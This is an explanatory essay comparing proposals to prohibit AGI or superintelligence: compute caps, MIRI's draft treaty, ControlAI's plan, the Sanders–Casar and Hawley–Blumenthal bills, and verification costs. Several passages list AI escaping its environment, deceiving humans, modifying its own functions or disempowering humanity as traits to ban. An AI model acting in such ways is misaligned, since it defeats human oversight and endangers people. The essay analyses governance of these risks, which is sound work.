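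Naming the outcome also helps close gaps. If a small team found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, a compute limit would not cover it, but the MIRI draft would, because it forbids building superintelligence "by any means". These are good reasons to name the outcome somewhere in a rule, but an inspector would still have to recognize it in time, and each proposal handles that problem differently.

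### Aguirre's three properties and two caps

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent AGI as well as superintelligence (Aguirre, 2025). *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines "full" AGI as a system that can do "essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top human expert level" and can also learn new skills. This definition is stricter than "any cognitive task a human can do", and no human could meet it.

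In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre accepts that no existing definition will get everyone to agree on whether AGI has arrived, and he doesn't ask regulators to apply this definition. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but passive.

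Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. In some cases, individuals could also face criminal liability. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. The developer would therefore have to show that a property is missing, which reverses the problem of proof that a ban on AGI would create.

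Lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe, and Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for the largest risks. He would therefore add licensing and two caps on computing:

| | Developers must report above | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed of operation | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The chips could help enforce the caps, for instance by connecting only to approved chips or shutting down when a license ran out. In Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure*, the United States would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. The United States would then press other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused.

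The caps are generous. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce one, so at the maximum speed it could write:

10^20 / (2 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^7 tokens per second

That is more text than ten million people could speak in the same time. Aguirre intends the caps to stop runaway progress to superintelligence, but concedes that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent a dangerous AGI. The training cap may soon matter, since forecasters expected about two models to exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

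### Calls for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports development. An accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

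More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the initial signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. The statement gives no method for detecting superintelligence, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign. It would be hard to get the same people to support a specific threshold in FLOP.

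In *The AI Ban We Need*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, supports a ban by recalling that countries came together quickly to stop the growth of the ozone hole (Miotti, 2025). The comparison is useful because the ozone treaty restricted particular chemicals, which customs officers could identify, rather than simply forbidding damage to the ozone layer.

ControlAI's own plan, *A Narrow Path*, works in a similar way. It seeks to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It would prohibit AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI whose abilities the developer can't bound in advance. It would also limit the general intelligence of AI systems, partly by licensing large-scale computing. An inspector could check for most of these without a definition of superintelligence, although "AI that improves other AI" now covers ordinary work at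 the leading companies.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines artificial superintelligence as AI so much more capable than people that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the treaty's limits has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector would then need only evidence about computing to prove a violation.

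| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a monitored facility |

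The training limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's, and GPT-4 exceeded it about twentyfold in 2023. People could keep using existing models.

The limit on chips is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. An H100 does about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach the training limit after:

10^24 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

That is two years, but if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three every year, then after three years the same 16 chips could match that model in 27 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the compute limits from becoming useless. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills,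 which is few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and in an emergency its director could change them immediately for up to thirty days.

The draft mainly controls training, which has become a bigger weakness since it was published. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model that could automate much of AI research already existed, governments would also have to control how people used it. Those controls would be more invasive, and governments might already need them, given how much of Anthropic's research its models now do.

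In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* had already described AGI and superintelligence as the danger and proposed a limit on compute as the remedy.

### Bills in Congress

Sanders announced his proposed ban on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose outlawing superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar published the bill three weeks later.

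*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill is broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Despite its title, the bill would therefore ban AGI. It might also ban much weaker systems, since Aguirre's essay gives Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, as an example of general-purpose AI at the average human level. The summary also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

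The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to the bill text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Any one of six traits is enough. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, and modify the system's own functions.

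Developers would also have to pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, they would submit plans before developing a system and get the department's approval before releasing it.

The Senate's other bill on superintelligence has a narrower trigger. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. According to a summary on Congress Docket, it defines artificial superintelligence by features such as long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. But it would have the Department of Energy evaluate "advanced" systems, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department would also study superintelligence, and the options it gives Congress could include nationalization.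 The department could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Sanders had tried a blunter method in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. Its findings quote the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, as *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows, but the moratorium itself applies to construction. Inspectors can see whether a data center is being built, but a developer could still train a powerful model in existing data centers.

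None of these bills has become law. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was still in committee in March 2026, when it gained another Republican cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass. Any of the three that Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends in January 2027. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

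### Official texts that call for study

Congress has put the term "artificial general intelligence" into one law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the provision, which is part of the annual defense act and took effect in December 2025. The provision required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must develop policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and examine whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and the provision expires at the end of that year.

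The provision uses "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it. This does little harm, because the only duties fall on the Pentagon, and a committee can study AGI without deciding exactly where it begins. The vagueness may even help, because the committee has to consider brain-inspired computing and cognitive science as possible routes to AGI, and a law based on training compute could miss both. An earlier bill called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, according to Congress Docket, but the final law dropped AGI from the name.

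The United Nations' work on the transition to AGI has no legal force either. In 2025 an expert panel reported to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel recommended an observatory to watch for AGI, a certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. Its brief described AGI as AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems. Governments would need to negotiate a much more precise definition before a convention could bind anyone.

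### What officials would enforce

Most of these texts are meant to prevent AGI or superintelligence, but the rules officials would enforce cover something easier to observe.

| Text | Outcome named | What officials would check | Duty or study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | AGI and superintelligence | Compute, plus autonomy, generality and intelligence | Would set duties |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | AI improving AI, escape, licenses | Would set duties |
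| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence | Not specified | Public appeal |
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence | Compute, chips and research | Would set duties |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people | Human-level ability, six precursor traits, developers' plans | Would set duties |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Superintelligence | Compute | Duties above 10^26 operations, study of superintelligence |
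| Data center bill | Superintelligence, in its findings | Construction | Would set a duty |
| Defense act, section 1535 | AGI | Whether the committee reports | Study |
| UN panel | AGI | Not specified | Advice |

Two proposals are exceptions to this pattern. Sanders and Casar would ban human-level AI directly as well as through its precursors, so a court might have to decide whether a system matched people across "a broad range" of tasks. Under Aguirre's liability rule, a court might have to decide how general a system was. Courts would then face the difficulties of defining AGI, in some cases in a criminal trial.

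The term can affect how a rule develops even if officials never apply it. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse. Nobody could derive this condition from a limit of 10^24 FLOP alone, because the number doesn't show what the limit is for.

### Disputes over the definition

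*Reason* objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that companies already sell. The sponsors said when they introduced it that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost word for word one of the banned traits. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs, so he may not intend a ban that broad.

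The ban on possession makes the problem worse, because anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is good at hacking, might be breaking the law. Reason also points out that the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

Better drafting could fix some of this, for instance by covering only systems that do most of the research needed to build their successors. But any early sign of superintelligence is likely to appear in useful systems, and a sign that appears only in superintelligence would come too late. Sanders and Casar chose early signs, so their ban would forbid a good deal of useful AI.

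The Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws often regulate categories that experts must interpret, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good defense of a licensing system, in which experts decide before a developer goes ahead, but a weaker one of prison sentences for people who had to guess what the experts would decide. Legislators could reserve prison for those who exceed a published compute limit or deceive an inspector, and leave judgments about generality to the licensing agency.

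Some people who share the sponsors' fears are also unconvinced by the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Whether anyone could verify a ban

A national ban might only change who builds the system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, they think other countries would need perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want a global agreement, and they want it to include physical inspections because neither side would believe the other's list of its own chips.

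Inspectors would have to track new chips and find those that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Someone might try to link many small clusters over the internet, so the draft also limits the memory in each cluster and the speed of the connections between them. Aguirre is more optimistic about privacy. He thinks inspectors would not need to see anyone's data or models, and that governments would need help from only a handful of large companies because so few make the relevant chips.

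Both proposals would get harder to enforce over time. As chips improve, breaking the rules takes a smaller and cheaper cluster, and ordinary equipment increasingly falls under the limits. Aguirre admits that compute could eventually become largely irrelevant, and that governments might then have to regulate by risk or ability instead.

Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that an unregulated race is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research. But if officials interpreted a ban on publishing better training methods broadly, it would affect far more scientists than those precedents suggest.

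Politics is the more immediate obstacle. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will for a treaty like theirs, and propose starting with transparency measures. Some people in the technology industry have told Casar they oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would tell the government to seek such agreements, but the American ban would take effect whether or not they were reached.

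### What a ban would cost

A compute limit does much more harm as a prohibition than as a filter for testing, because nobody can use the harmless models it blocks. MIRI's limit would stop companies from training replacements for nearly all of today's leading general-purpose models, including any that might have helped cure a disease. Aguirre's limit would do far less of this harm but might allow a dangerous AGI. Nobody knows which limit between the two would prevent the catastrophe with the least harm.

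Supporters reply that people would keep many of the benefits. The MIRI draft exempts safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. Aguirre would steer companies toward "Tool AI", which helps people without combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Keep the Future Human argues that Tool AI would still be an enormous industry. People could plausibly keep the benefits of tasks that a narrow system can do, but some valuable work may need a system that is both general and very capable.

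Scher and colleagues argue that the losses are worth bearing because even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But the value of a ban depends on how much it reduces that chance. Let p be the risk without a ban, s the chance that the ban holds, and r the risk if it fails. If a ban that holds removes the risk completely, it lowers the overall risk by:

p − (1 − s) × r

Suppose p is 10% and the ban has an even chance of holding. If it fails, secret projects might take less care than today's companies and raise the risk to 12%. The ban would then reduce the chance of extinction by 4 percentage points, which would justify an enormous economic cost. If secret projects raised the risk to 20%, the overall chance of extinction would stay at 10% with the ban. These figures are invented, but they show why two people who agree that superintelligence could kill everyone may still disagree about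 a ban if they disagree about how well inspectors can find hidden chips.
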